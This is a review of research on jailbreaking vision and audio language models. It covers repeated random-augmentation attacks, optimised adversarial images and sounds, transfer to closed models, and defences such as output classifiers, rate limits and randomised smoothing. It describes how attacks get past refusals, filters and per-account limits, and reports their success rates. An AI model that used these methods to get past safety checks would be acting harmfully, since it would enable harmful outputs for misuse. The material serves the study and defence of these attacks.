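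Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread of difficulty directly. They assume that the single-attempt chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes for each request in the first $n$ attempts. The fitted parameter $\alpha$ plays the role of $b$ above, and the forecast is

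$$\text{success}(N) \approx 1-\big(1-\text{success}(n)\big)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In tests with three kinds of text attack on two models, forecasts from 100 attempts were off from the true success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average. Forecasts that put each request's observed success rate into the simple formula were off by 12 points.

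Their results also show why anyone comparing attacks has to report the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaking text, but did better by the fifteenth.

### Is it the transform or the variety?

To measure the effect of repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording 500 times. With random changes, the success rate after 500 attempts was 3 times as high as with the unaltered recordings on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

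On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 attempts with images of plain white lettering on black never succeeded. The paper gives a 56% success rate for altered images after the same number of attempts, but this must be an error, because the rate after all 7,200 attempts was only 33%. The 56% figure is probably the model's rate for text, which was 56.6% after 500 attempts.

Random changes to the input can also replace much of the randomness in the model's answers. At a temperature of 0, repeating unaltered text requests gained almost nothing, but random changes still worked. Their success rate on text was 0.7 to 28 points lower than at a temperature of 1, depending on the model. The difference was larger for audio, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that filters in the audio models remove part of the variation before it reaches the language model.

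Most successful inputs were not reliable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent each successful recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times, the median success rate was only about 2%. The average was 15% because a minority of recordings worked fairly often. Successful text and image inputs were somewhat more reliable, working 30% and 25% of the time on average.

Audio changes that worked on one request also tended to fail on others. The researchers applied 480 random combinations of changes to every request, and no combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash or Pro. Combining the most promising changes by hand did little better, succeeding on at most 5% of requests on Flash and 8% on Pro. They found no clear relationship between a request's topic and the changes that worked on it.

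The request itself was a better predictor of how many attempts an attack needed. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8 for text. A tester can therefore use results from one model to identify requests that will probably be hard on another. Breaking one request still teaches an attacker little about which transform to use on the next.

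Small differences in a recording could make an attack much less reliable. When the researchers reapplied the same changes to the same request, small random differences in the speed-changing software produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of its samples. Average reliability fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Speeding up the original request by 10% before applying the changes cut reliability to about a tenth.

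These drops suggest that two recordings a person can't tell apart may have quite different chances of success. They don't mean that small changes generally make a model safer. The researchers had picked the original recordings because they worked, so an average variation would probably do worse even if small changes were equally likely to help or hurt.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack works because the changes add variety to the input, not because any particular change is effective. The low reliability and poor transfer support this, at least for audio. But their main audio runs varied six things at once, so those runs don't show how much variety noise alone could provide.

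Redrawing only the noise may add too little variety, because a new draw of Gaussian noise at the same level hardly changes the average of an image patch, whereas a new font or speaking speed changes the input throughout. But the recordings that sounded identical differed by even less than a faint hiss would cause, so noise may still be enough. An experiment that compared attempts with only the noise redrawn against an equal number of clean attempts would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one for refusals.

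### Using earlier answers to guide the search

Unlike Best-of-N, a guided search uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next change, which should save attempts if similar inputs have similar chances of success. Hughes and colleagues doubted that this would work well for audio, because even a small change to a successful recording usually made it less reliable.

In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried repeating attacks with different audio transforms, using a benchmark called AJailBench. They converted 1,495 written prompts that had already got past the safety measures of older ChatGPT models into synthetic speech. Their software could alter the speech in seven ways, including changing its pitch, speed or volume and adding everyday sounds. Bayesian optimisation chose which changes to apply and how strongly, favouring settings similar to those that had so far produced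 the answers least like a standard refusal.

The search also had to preserve the meaning of the prompt. Three people rated how intelligible 150 altered recordings were, and the researchers used the ratings to limit how much a transcript of the altered speech could differ from the original. Without this limit, a search that rewards non-refusals could make the speech unintelligible.

The table compares the original recordings with those the search produced. "No refusal phrase" is the share of answers that contain no refusal wording, such as an apology for being unable to help. Song and colleagues count these answers as successful attacks. "Policy violation" is the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to break OpenAI's usage rules.

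| Model | No refusal phrase, original → searched | Policy violation, original → searched |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

The researchers designed the search to reduce refusal phrases, and it did so in all five models. But policy violations and the relevance of the answers also fell in all five. Most likely, many of the extra "successes" were vague or off-topic replies. Harmfulness scores are slight evidence against this, since they rose in four models, with the largest increase in Gemini, from 3.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

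The fall in violations is uncertain. The violation rates for the original recordings match those that Song and colleagues report for the whole benchmark, but the refusal figures don't, so the two columns may cover different sets of prompts. Song and colleagues also don't compare the guided search with the same number of random attempts, so their results don't show that the guidance caused the gain.

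The search used each of the seven transforms between about 12% and 16% of the time, close to the 14% that an even split would give. This fits the view that variety matters more than any one transform.

For images, *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning* (Noheria and Yao, 2026) describes an attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash called "adaptive noising", though it adds no random noise. The attack asks the model which part of an image looks unsafe, then blurs, filters or recolours that part, and repeats this up to five times. A similar loop rewrites the text of the request.

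| Set of image and text pairs | Unaltered | Image changes only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL, harm | 10.6% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 52.1% |
| SPA-VL, help | 6.4% | 10.2% | 35.1% | 32.8% |
| VLGuard | 18.8% | 17.9% | 41.5% | 41.3% |

Changing the image alone made little difference. Successes on the SPA-VL harm set rose from 28 to 37 out of 265, an increase of about 1.2 standard errors, and the success rate fell slightly on the larger VLGuard set. Rewriting the request produced nearly all of the gain, but that gain is hard to interpret because the rewritten requests are often milder than the originals and the scoring relies on a model's own confidence that an answer is safe or unsafe.

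Wording also worked better than random changes to the sound in the Best-of-N study. Hughes and colleagues had a language model refine a spoken introduction to place before each request. Without random changes, the best of 164 introductions succeeded on 76.7% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 71% for 7,200 random attempts without an introduction.

### Later models

In the largest independent test of repeated audio changes, Peng and colleagues made 600 random variants of each of 246 spoken requests and tried them on 12 audio models, including GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, 54.2% of the requests succeeded at least once, compared with 21.5% for a single attempt with clean speech. The results confirm that the attack works on more models, but they don't separate the effect of the audio changes from the effect of 599 extra attempts.

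The judge adds further uncertainty, because false successes accumulate over 600 attempts. A manual check of 180 answers found a false-positive rate of 1.7%. About half of the requests never appeared to succeed, so false positives must have been rarer than 1.7% or concentrated on certain requests, but they could still inflate the result.

Feng and colleagues repeated the text version of the attack on GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025, and measured success rates of 92.6% or 88.6% after 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. Nobody appears to have published a test of the image or audio version on the leading models of 2026. The older rates are therefore a poor guide to how those models would respond, especially since companies now often add separate safety classifiers.

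### Output classifiers and limits on attempts

An output classifier checks each answer and blocks those it flags as harmful. If it missed a random 10% of harmful answers, it would cut the chance of success per attempt from 0.2% to 0.02%. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would fall from 63% to under 10%, but an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would again have a 63% chance. A classifier that detected every harmful answer to a particular request would stop the attack on that request, however many attempts the attacker made.

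The measured effects lie between these cases. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of single clean requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the success rate over 600 altered attempts fell only from 54.2% to 37.8%. A tester who measured only single attempts would have thought the problem almost solved. Microsoft's Azure filter lowered the success rate over repeated attempts to 42.0% and raised the average number of attempts per successful attack from 58 to 118.

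Two system prompts that told the models to reject harmful requests did better than either filter, lowering the repeated rate to about 30%. But one of them also reduced accuracy on ordinary spoken questions by up to 6.3%.

Work on text shows the same gap between single and repeated attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on one model but still failed on 12 of 100 requests when the attacker had 100 attempts at each. Mathematical guarantees can have this weakness too. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on a safety filter's risk, but the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can send many variants.

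A provider can also limit the number of attempts. Making 7,200 attempts takes 12 hours at ten requests a minute and 72 days at 100 requests a day. As a rough estimate from the success curves, stopping an attacker after 100 text attempts instead of 10,000 would have lowered success on GPT-4o from 89% to 49%. Rate limits already hinder testers, and are the reason Hughes and colleagues used only 74 requests to test single audio changes on GPT-4o.

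Peng and colleagues consider the strongest audio attacks impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds per request. That seems too optimistic, since a program can run the attacks unattended. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, which weakens per-account limits.

A provider can detect that repeated attempts resemble one another. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a text classifier that groups similar requests from all users and judges each group as a whole. It stopped ordinary Best-of-N, but attacks designed to get around the grouping succeeded. A version for images or audio would have to recognise the same request under different fonts, voices or noise.

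## Random noise compared with optimised perturbations

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which change to an image or recording will help most, instead of trying random ones. In theory, a calculated change can be hundreds of times more effective than noise of the same size. The measured advantage is much smaller. In one vision-language model, random noise raised the share of toxic outputs by 9 percentage points, while optimised images raised it by 19 to 32. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage holds for closed models, whose weights the attacker can't see.

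### Why direction matters more than size

Suppose that a model's willingness to comply depended on a linear score

$$s(x) = w\cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

where $x$ lists the $d$ pixel values of an image and $w_i$ is the weight of each value. Gaussian noise raises some terms of this sum and lowers others, and most of the changes cancel. What remains is typically about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. The noise itself is much longer, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because it alters every value. If an attacker spends the same length on a change that points exactly along $w$, nothing cancels:

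$$\text{random: } \sigma\lVert w\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{aligned: } \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w\rVert$$

The aligned change moves the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as the noise does. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so the factor is about 582. An aligned change could therefore match noise with a sigma of 0.1 by altering each value by about 0.00017. That is less than a twentieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it.

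Attackers usually limit the change to each pixel value, not the total length of the perturbation. The best attack then moves every value by the limit $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, which shifts the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights follow a normal distribution, this shift is about 464 times the typical effect of noise with a sigma of $\epsilon$. If only 100 of the values affected the score, all equally, the shift would be 10 times the typical effect of noise. The advantage therefore depends on how widely the model's sensitivity is spread over the pixels.

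Trying many random noise patterns closes little of this gap. The best of 10,000 patterns typically moves a linear score by about 3.9 times $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, far below 582. Repetition can still succeed often, as it did in the Best-of-N study, because some requests need only a small change in the score and the model's answers vary even for the same input.

### What researchers showed for classifiers

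Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ applies to classifiers that assign labels to images. Let $r^*$ be the smallest change that alters the label. With a linear classifier, a change in a random direction has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $r^*$ to do the same. They also considered an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions, and who then needs a change of length

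$$\lVert r_m\rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^*\rVert$$

If an attacker can optimise over $m$ of the input's $d$ directions, pure random noise corresponds to $m = 1$ and full optimisation to $m = d$. An attacker restricted to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best one, so noise can be dangerous without being very carefully optimised.

The proof extends to neural networks if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. In four networks, the formula's predictions were within about 10% of the measured averages for values of $m$ down to a hundredth of $d$. The measurements did not include values near $m = 1$, where the proof requires a much flatter boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the same scaling for Gaussian noise and reported that it accurately predicted the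 behaviour of image networks.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the geometry in reverse. They asked what a classifier's mistakes on noisy images reveal about the nearest image that would fool it. For a linear classifier that mislabels a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

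$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\, z(\mu)$$

where $z$ again converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 1% of copies with a sigma of 0.1 cause an error, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. In the small images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with 3,072 values per image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, or 24 times as much. At 336 by 336 pixels it would be 250 times as much.

Neural networks came close to this prediction. For example, one ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula gave a distance of 0.246 from the clean image to the nearest "poodle", and a search found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples don't need a special explanation, because a classifier that makes even rare mistakes in noise should have errors very close to clean images.

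### What doesn't carry over to text

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that makes no assumption about the model. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, below one half, falls into any set of images, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma z(\mu)$ of that set. The set could be all the images that lead a language model at temperature 0 to comply with a particular harmful request. If 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ worked, at least half of all the copies would be within about 0.23 of an image that works. The theorem gives no bound for a model that never complies under noise, and an attacker would still have to find the working image.

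The other results are harder to apply. A classifier makes one choice, but a language model chooses hundreds of words in sequence, and it can begin to comply and then refuse. Attackers therefore often maximise the probability of a whole target text $t$,

$$\log p(t\mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

which is not a linear function of the image. Success is also more specific. Any wrong label counts as an error for a classifier, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a harmful and relevant answer. Finally, a model that samples its words can refuse once and comply the next time with the same image, so there is no fixed boundary to measure a distance from.

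### The measured gap for images

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* tested both optimised images and random noise on MiniGPT-4-13B, with the same 1,200 prompts and toxicity scoring. The optimised images came from the 2023 study whose design it followed. A limit of 16 means no pixel value changed by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Image | Attack success rate | Rise over clean |
|---|---|---|
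| Clean | 34.8% | – |
| Random noise, sigma about 0.1 | 44.1% | 9.3 points |
| Optimised, limit 16 | 53.6% | 18.8 points |
| Optimised, limit 32 | 59.4% | 24.6 points |
| Optimised, limit 64 | 67.2% | 32.4 points |

The optimised images raised the rate by 2.0 to 3.5 times as much as noise did, which is a real advantage but far below the factor of 582. Even the weakest of them produced twice the rise while changing the image less than the noise, which had a sigma of at least 25 on the same scale.

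The 100% ceiling on a percentage, which keeps it from growing as a score can, is only a small part of the explanation. With a clean rate of 34.8%, the largest possible rise is 65.2 points, only seven times the rise from noise. But converting the rates to positions on the normal curve, which removes most of the ceiling's effect, leaves the ratios almost unchanged at 2.0 to 3.4.

More importantly, the two rises probably have different causes. Because the linear effect of random noise averages out to zero, a consistent rise in toxicity must come from something else. The factor of 582 compares the typical sizes of two shifts in a score, and the experiment measures neither shift.

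The score is also far from linear over changes this large. If it were linear, raising the limit from 16 to 64 would have quadrupled the effect of the optimised image, but the effect grew by a factor of only 1.7. The attacker also had to use one image for many prompts, although the best direction probably differs from prompt to prompt. And the optimisation targeted the test only indirectly, by making the model more likely to write a small collection of insulting sentences. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), who reused these sentences for an audio attack in *I am bad*, count 66 of them. An image optimised for those sentences won't be the one that draws the most toxic continuations from 1,200 other prompts.

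Tests on three models fine-tuned with noisy images show that the ratio is unstable. The cells give the rates in per cent for clean images, random noise and optimised images with a limit of 32.

| Fine-tuned model | Any toxic output | Identity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9 / 34.5 / 70.6 | 0.8 / 2.1 / 26.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6 / 42.3 / 62.5 | 4.6 / 3.1 / 7.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0 / 16.5 / 53.7 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 9.8 |

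For MiniGPT-4, optimised perturbations now raise the rate about 75 times as much as random noise does, mainly because noise has almost no effect any more. The ratio isn't meaningful for LLaVA, because noise lowered the rate. A tester who found that noise no longer harmed these models could easily have thought them safe against altered images in general.

Random noise and optimised images also produce different kinds of output. Random noise caused no clear rise in identity attacks in the original models, but optimised images raised their share from under 1% to 27% in the fine-tuned InternVL2. This fits the target sentences, many of which insult particular groups. An attacker can aim an optimised image, but not random noise, at a chosen kind of harm.

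### Optimised sound and plain noise

The most direct comparison for audio concerns transcription rather than harmful answers. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used full access to Qwen2-Audio's weights to compute background noise that disrupts the model's understanding of speech. They compared this noise with random noise of similar strength on 2,000 four-second clips. The random noise was uniform, meaning every value between two limits was equally likely.

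An attack succeeded if the model was more uncertain about its own transcript than it was for 99% of the clean clips. At an amplitude limit of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, random noise succeeded on 17.15% of clips and optimised noise on 62.75%. At a limit of 0.01, the figures were 5.65% and 15.45%. After subtracting the 1% of clean clips that would also count, the success rate for optimised noise was about three to four times that for random noise. The linear model gives a factor of 253 for a four-second clip, which has 64,000 samples.

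None of this shows that the optimised noise weakens refusals. In a second test, Sadasivan and colleagues used noise with no audible speech to make Qwen2-Audio output an exact phrase, such as a command to delete calendar events. They succeeded in every trial across 12 settings, though the model only wrote the phrase and was not connected to a calendar. They did not test random noise for comparison, but it would almost never produce a chosen phrase by chance.

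Kang, Xu and Li (2025), in *AdvWave*, did aim for harmful answers. With access to the weights of three audio models, they added a short optimised sound after each of 520 spoken harmful requests. A judge model rated 19.7% of the answers to the unaltered recordings as harmful and 74.6% of the answers to the altered ones. Two of the models also appear in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, which allows a rough comparison with white noise:

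| Model | Clean → white noise | Clean → optimised sound |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.3% → 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% → 12.2% | 1.5% → 88.4% |

The studies used different requests and judges, and the white noise was very faint. Kang and colleagues also did not test an ordinary sound of the same length as a control, so some of the rise could come from adding any sound. That could hardly explain the 87-point rise in Qwen2-Audio, because none of the 20 single edits in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* had an effect that large on that model.

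Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, attacked newer models, including two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, again with access to the weights. They altered a recording of a harmless question about the weather to make the model respond with harmful text. Under the strictest of three scoring methods, the attack succeeded for 70.5% of 23 requests from one benchmark and 46.4% of 100 requests from another, averaged over five models. Under the most lenient, it succeeded for 80.9% and 74.8%. For comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 99% of ordinary spoken requests in *MUSE*.

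Dingeto and colleagues call their changes subtle, but their limit of 0.2 is twice the larger limit that Sadasivan and colleagues used, and a change that size can be louder than the speech. All six listeners still recognised the question. Dingeto and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength. The attack starts by getting the model to write the harmful text, so an attacker has that text before the recording is finished. The attack is therefore more a danger to other people who play the recording than a way to obtain information.

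Optimised sounds may be so much more effective partly because they can carry a message. Gupta and colleagues examined how the open model SALMONN-7B interpreted their optimised sounds and found first-person toxic speech that human listeners couldn't hear. They had optimised the sounds to produce insulting sentences, so sounds optimised for other goals might contain something different. Random noise is extremely unlikely to contain a sentence, even if a tester redraws it many times.

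### The dispute over closed models

An attacker who computes an image on an open model can use it against a closed one only if the attack transfers.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimised image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the models they were optimised for, but almost never on others, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised for eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

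Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and had overlapping training data, an image optimised on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Transfer became strong when the image was optimised on eight models very similar to the target, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. The researchers did not claim that transfer is impossible, and they tested only open models.

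*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports the opposite. Human judges found that its attack succeeded on just over half of the harmful requests to nine commercial models, with rates of 42.5% on GPT-4o and 20% on GPT-4.1. But the attack combines an optimised image with a rewritten request and text designed to get past content filters, and the commercial results don't separate the image's effect from the text's.

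They tested the image alone on six open models. It had been optimised for MiniGPT-4's encoder, and on the other five models it raised the average success rate from 14.5% to 53.5%:

| Model | No attack | Image alone |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% |

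Except for Llama's, these rises are too large to dismiss, and they conflict with the earlier failures. The studies optimised for different goals, which may explain some of the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for the model's final answers, which may exploit details of one language model. Yang and colleagues instead made the encoder's output resemble a harmful instruction, and they argue that this transfers because many models represent images in similar ways. The controls may also differ. The 2024 study compared each optimised image with its unoptimised starting image. If the "no attack" condition in the later study had no image, part of the rise could come from simply adding one.

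For closed models, the most relevant figures in *Multi-Faceted Attack* come from an older optimised-image method included for comparison. It succeeded on 85% of requests to MiniGPT-4 but on only 7.5% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rates were higher for Gemini 2.0 Pro (25%) and Grok 2 Vision (22.5%), though without a clean baseline it is unclear how much the image contributed. There is even less evidence for audio. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that their noise still worked when Qwen2-Audio had a different system prompt, but this isn't transfer to another model. Dingeto and colleagues left transfer to future work.

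A tester could measure an optimised image's advantage over random noise on a closed model by sending each request separately with the original picture, the optimised version, and a version with the same pixel changes in shuffled positions. Shuffling keeps the size of the change but destroys its direction. If the optimised and shuffled versions had the same success rate, the optimisation would have given the attacker no advantage over random noise.

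## Noise as a defence and in safety training

Random noise can undo most of the effect of an optimised perturbation while leaving the picture readable, so developers also use it as a defence. They can add noise to an image before the model answers, or train the model on noisy images. Both methods have reduced harmful outputs in tests, but they usually lower accuracy or require more computation. Their main weakness is that an attacker who expects the noise can design a perturbation that still works despite it.

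### Why noise disrupts a tuned perturbation

Noise would be no defence at all if the model's response to an image were linear. Suppose that the score is $w\cdot x$, the attacker adds $\delta$ and the defender adds noise $\eta$:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + w\cdot\eta$$

In a linear model, the noise adds a small random amount to the score and leaves the attacker's term $w\cdot\delta$ unchanged. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a related result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showing that taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input leaves a linear classifier unchanged. When noise does weaken an attack, it must be because the model's response is nonlinear.

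An optimised perturbation moves the image to a point where the harmful output is unusually likely, and most small steps away from that point make it less likely. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* describes this using the attacker's loss, which falls as the output gets closer to the harmful target. The average effect of weak noise on this loss depends on the loss's curvature, as it does for the probability of toxic text.

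Wang and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's loss curves upwards around the perturbed image, like the bottom of a bowl, so noise raises the loss on average and weakens the attack. This is plausible but not certain, because an attacker's search often stops at the limit on perturbation size, where the loss may still be falling.

The curvature can differ between images, so noise can make a model's output more toxic with a clean picture and less toxic with an optimised one. The picture stays readable because its main shapes have strong contrast and cover many pixels, over which the noise largely averages out.

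### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns this effect into a mathematical guarantee for classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for the method, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest one possible without knowing more about the classifier. If it gives the most common label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$, no change shorter than

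$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[z(p_A)-z(p_B)\big]$$

can alter the result. Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, as before. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma z(p_A)$.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the observed share. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by $\delta$ then lowers the share from $p_A$ to

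$$\Phi\Big(z(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$. The label keeps its majority as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $\sigma z(p_A)$. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate how close a classifier's nearest mistake is. For the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee, because no classifier can do worse than the one with the flat boundary.

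At a sigma of 0.25 and a share of 90%, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. A typical attack might change every value of a 336 by 336 colour image by 16/255, which gives a change of length 36.5, or 114 times the radius. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.32 would alter each value by about a seventh of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

A larger majority among the noisy copies wouldn't increase the certified radius enough. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the defender could only be 99.9% confident that the true share was above 99.993%. That gives a radius of about 3.8 sigma, or 0.95 when sigma is 0.25. Certifying a radius of 36.5 would require a sigma of almost 10, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.

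Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, so the radius can grow with resolution. But the length of a change that alters every pixel by a fixed amount grows at the same rate, so higher resolution doesn't help the radius cover such a change.

Their ImageNet results show how quickly the certified share of images falls as the radius grows. "Certified" is the share of test images that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee at that radius, and "accuracy" is the share it labelled correctly with or without a guarantee.

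| Radius | Certified | Accuracy | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The classifier was a ResNet-50, which labels about 76% of images correctly when no noise is added. Cohen and colleagues had to train it on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognise objects through strong noise. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Using the majority label without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but this gave no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

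The guarantee does not cover changes beyond the radius. Noise may stop a much larger perturbation in practice, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The guarantee is also about consistency rather than safety, so if a model complies with a harmful request on most noisy copies, smoothing certifies that it will keep complying within the radius.

### Voting on open-ended answers

A majority vote needs answers that fall into a few groups, but a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Ten refusals in different words would count as ten answers with one vote each.

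*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing to generated text by adding a judge, usually another language model, that either labels each answer harmful or harmless or groups answers that mean the same thing. With harm labels, the guarantee for a two-label classifier applies directly, but it covers only the label, and the system still has to choose which answer to send to the user.

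The judge also makes mistakes. If it is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ in each direction and labels a share $q$ of the answers harmless, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

For example, if the judge labels 90% of answers harmless and is wrong 5% of the time, the true share of harmless answers is 94.4%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the error rate can safely use the judge's figure if most answers are harmless and the error rate is below one half.

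This conclusion depends on the judge mislabelling harmless and harmful answers at the same rate, which real judges may not do. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones. If it labels 90% of the answers harmless, only 86% are, and the correct radius at a sigma of 0.25 is 0.27 instead of 0.32. An attacker could make this worse with an image that leads the model to write harmful answers the judge tends to miss.

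The number of copies matters more for a language model than for a classifier, because the model must generate a full answer for each one. At one second per answer, 100,000 copies would take almost 28 hours. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss. With 900 harmless answers out of 1,000, the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 0.28, compared with 0.32 for unlimited copies.

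If a certificate covers only changes to the image, an attacker who can also edit the text may succeed with two changes that would each be harmless alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender can't certify the image and the text separately and then combine the two guarantees. It derives a joint certificate for a safety filter that judges the text and image together, which avoids the problem of voting on free text. The filter was tested on memes whose words and picture are each harmless alone but hateful together.

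The filter can also block a request without a majority. If it blocks whenever the share of "unsafe" verdicts is above a low threshold $\tau$, the image-only radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\big[z(p_A)-z(\tau)\big]$$

With a sigma of 0.25, a share of 90% and a threshold of 10%, the radius is 0.64, twice what a majority vote would give. The lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms, because the filter would block a harmless picture if just over a tenth of its noisy copies looked unsafe.

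### SmoothGuard

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, gave up the certificate in order to use far fewer copies. Their defence works like this:

1. The software makes nine copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.1 to each, and keeps the original as a tenth version. It leaves the written prompt unchanged, because changing the text severely lowered the model's performance.
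2. The model answers the prompt once for each version.
3. A small language model, RoBERTa, turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar content are close together.
4. A clustering program divides the ten vectors into two groups.
5. The software takes the larger group and returns the answer closest to its centre.

The original version is included to protect the quality of ordinary answers. If an attack works on the original but on few of the noisy copies, the harmful answer should end up in the smaller group.

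Su and colleagues paired harmful written requests from MM-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, with an image optimised in advance for each model. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard-7B, judged the answers. The average attack success rate over seven categories fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On LLaVA, the defence reduced attack success much more for requests about fraud (51% to 17%) than for requests for sexual content (54% to 46%). The Qwen percentages match a fall from 22 to 10 successes in 833 requests, which is about two standard errors, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

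The results table has no rate for the same requests with an ordinary picture, so it doesn't show how many of LLaVA's harmful answers came from the optimised image. It also has no rate for a single noisy copy. One copy might have done nearly as well as ten, in which case the clustering would add little except computation.

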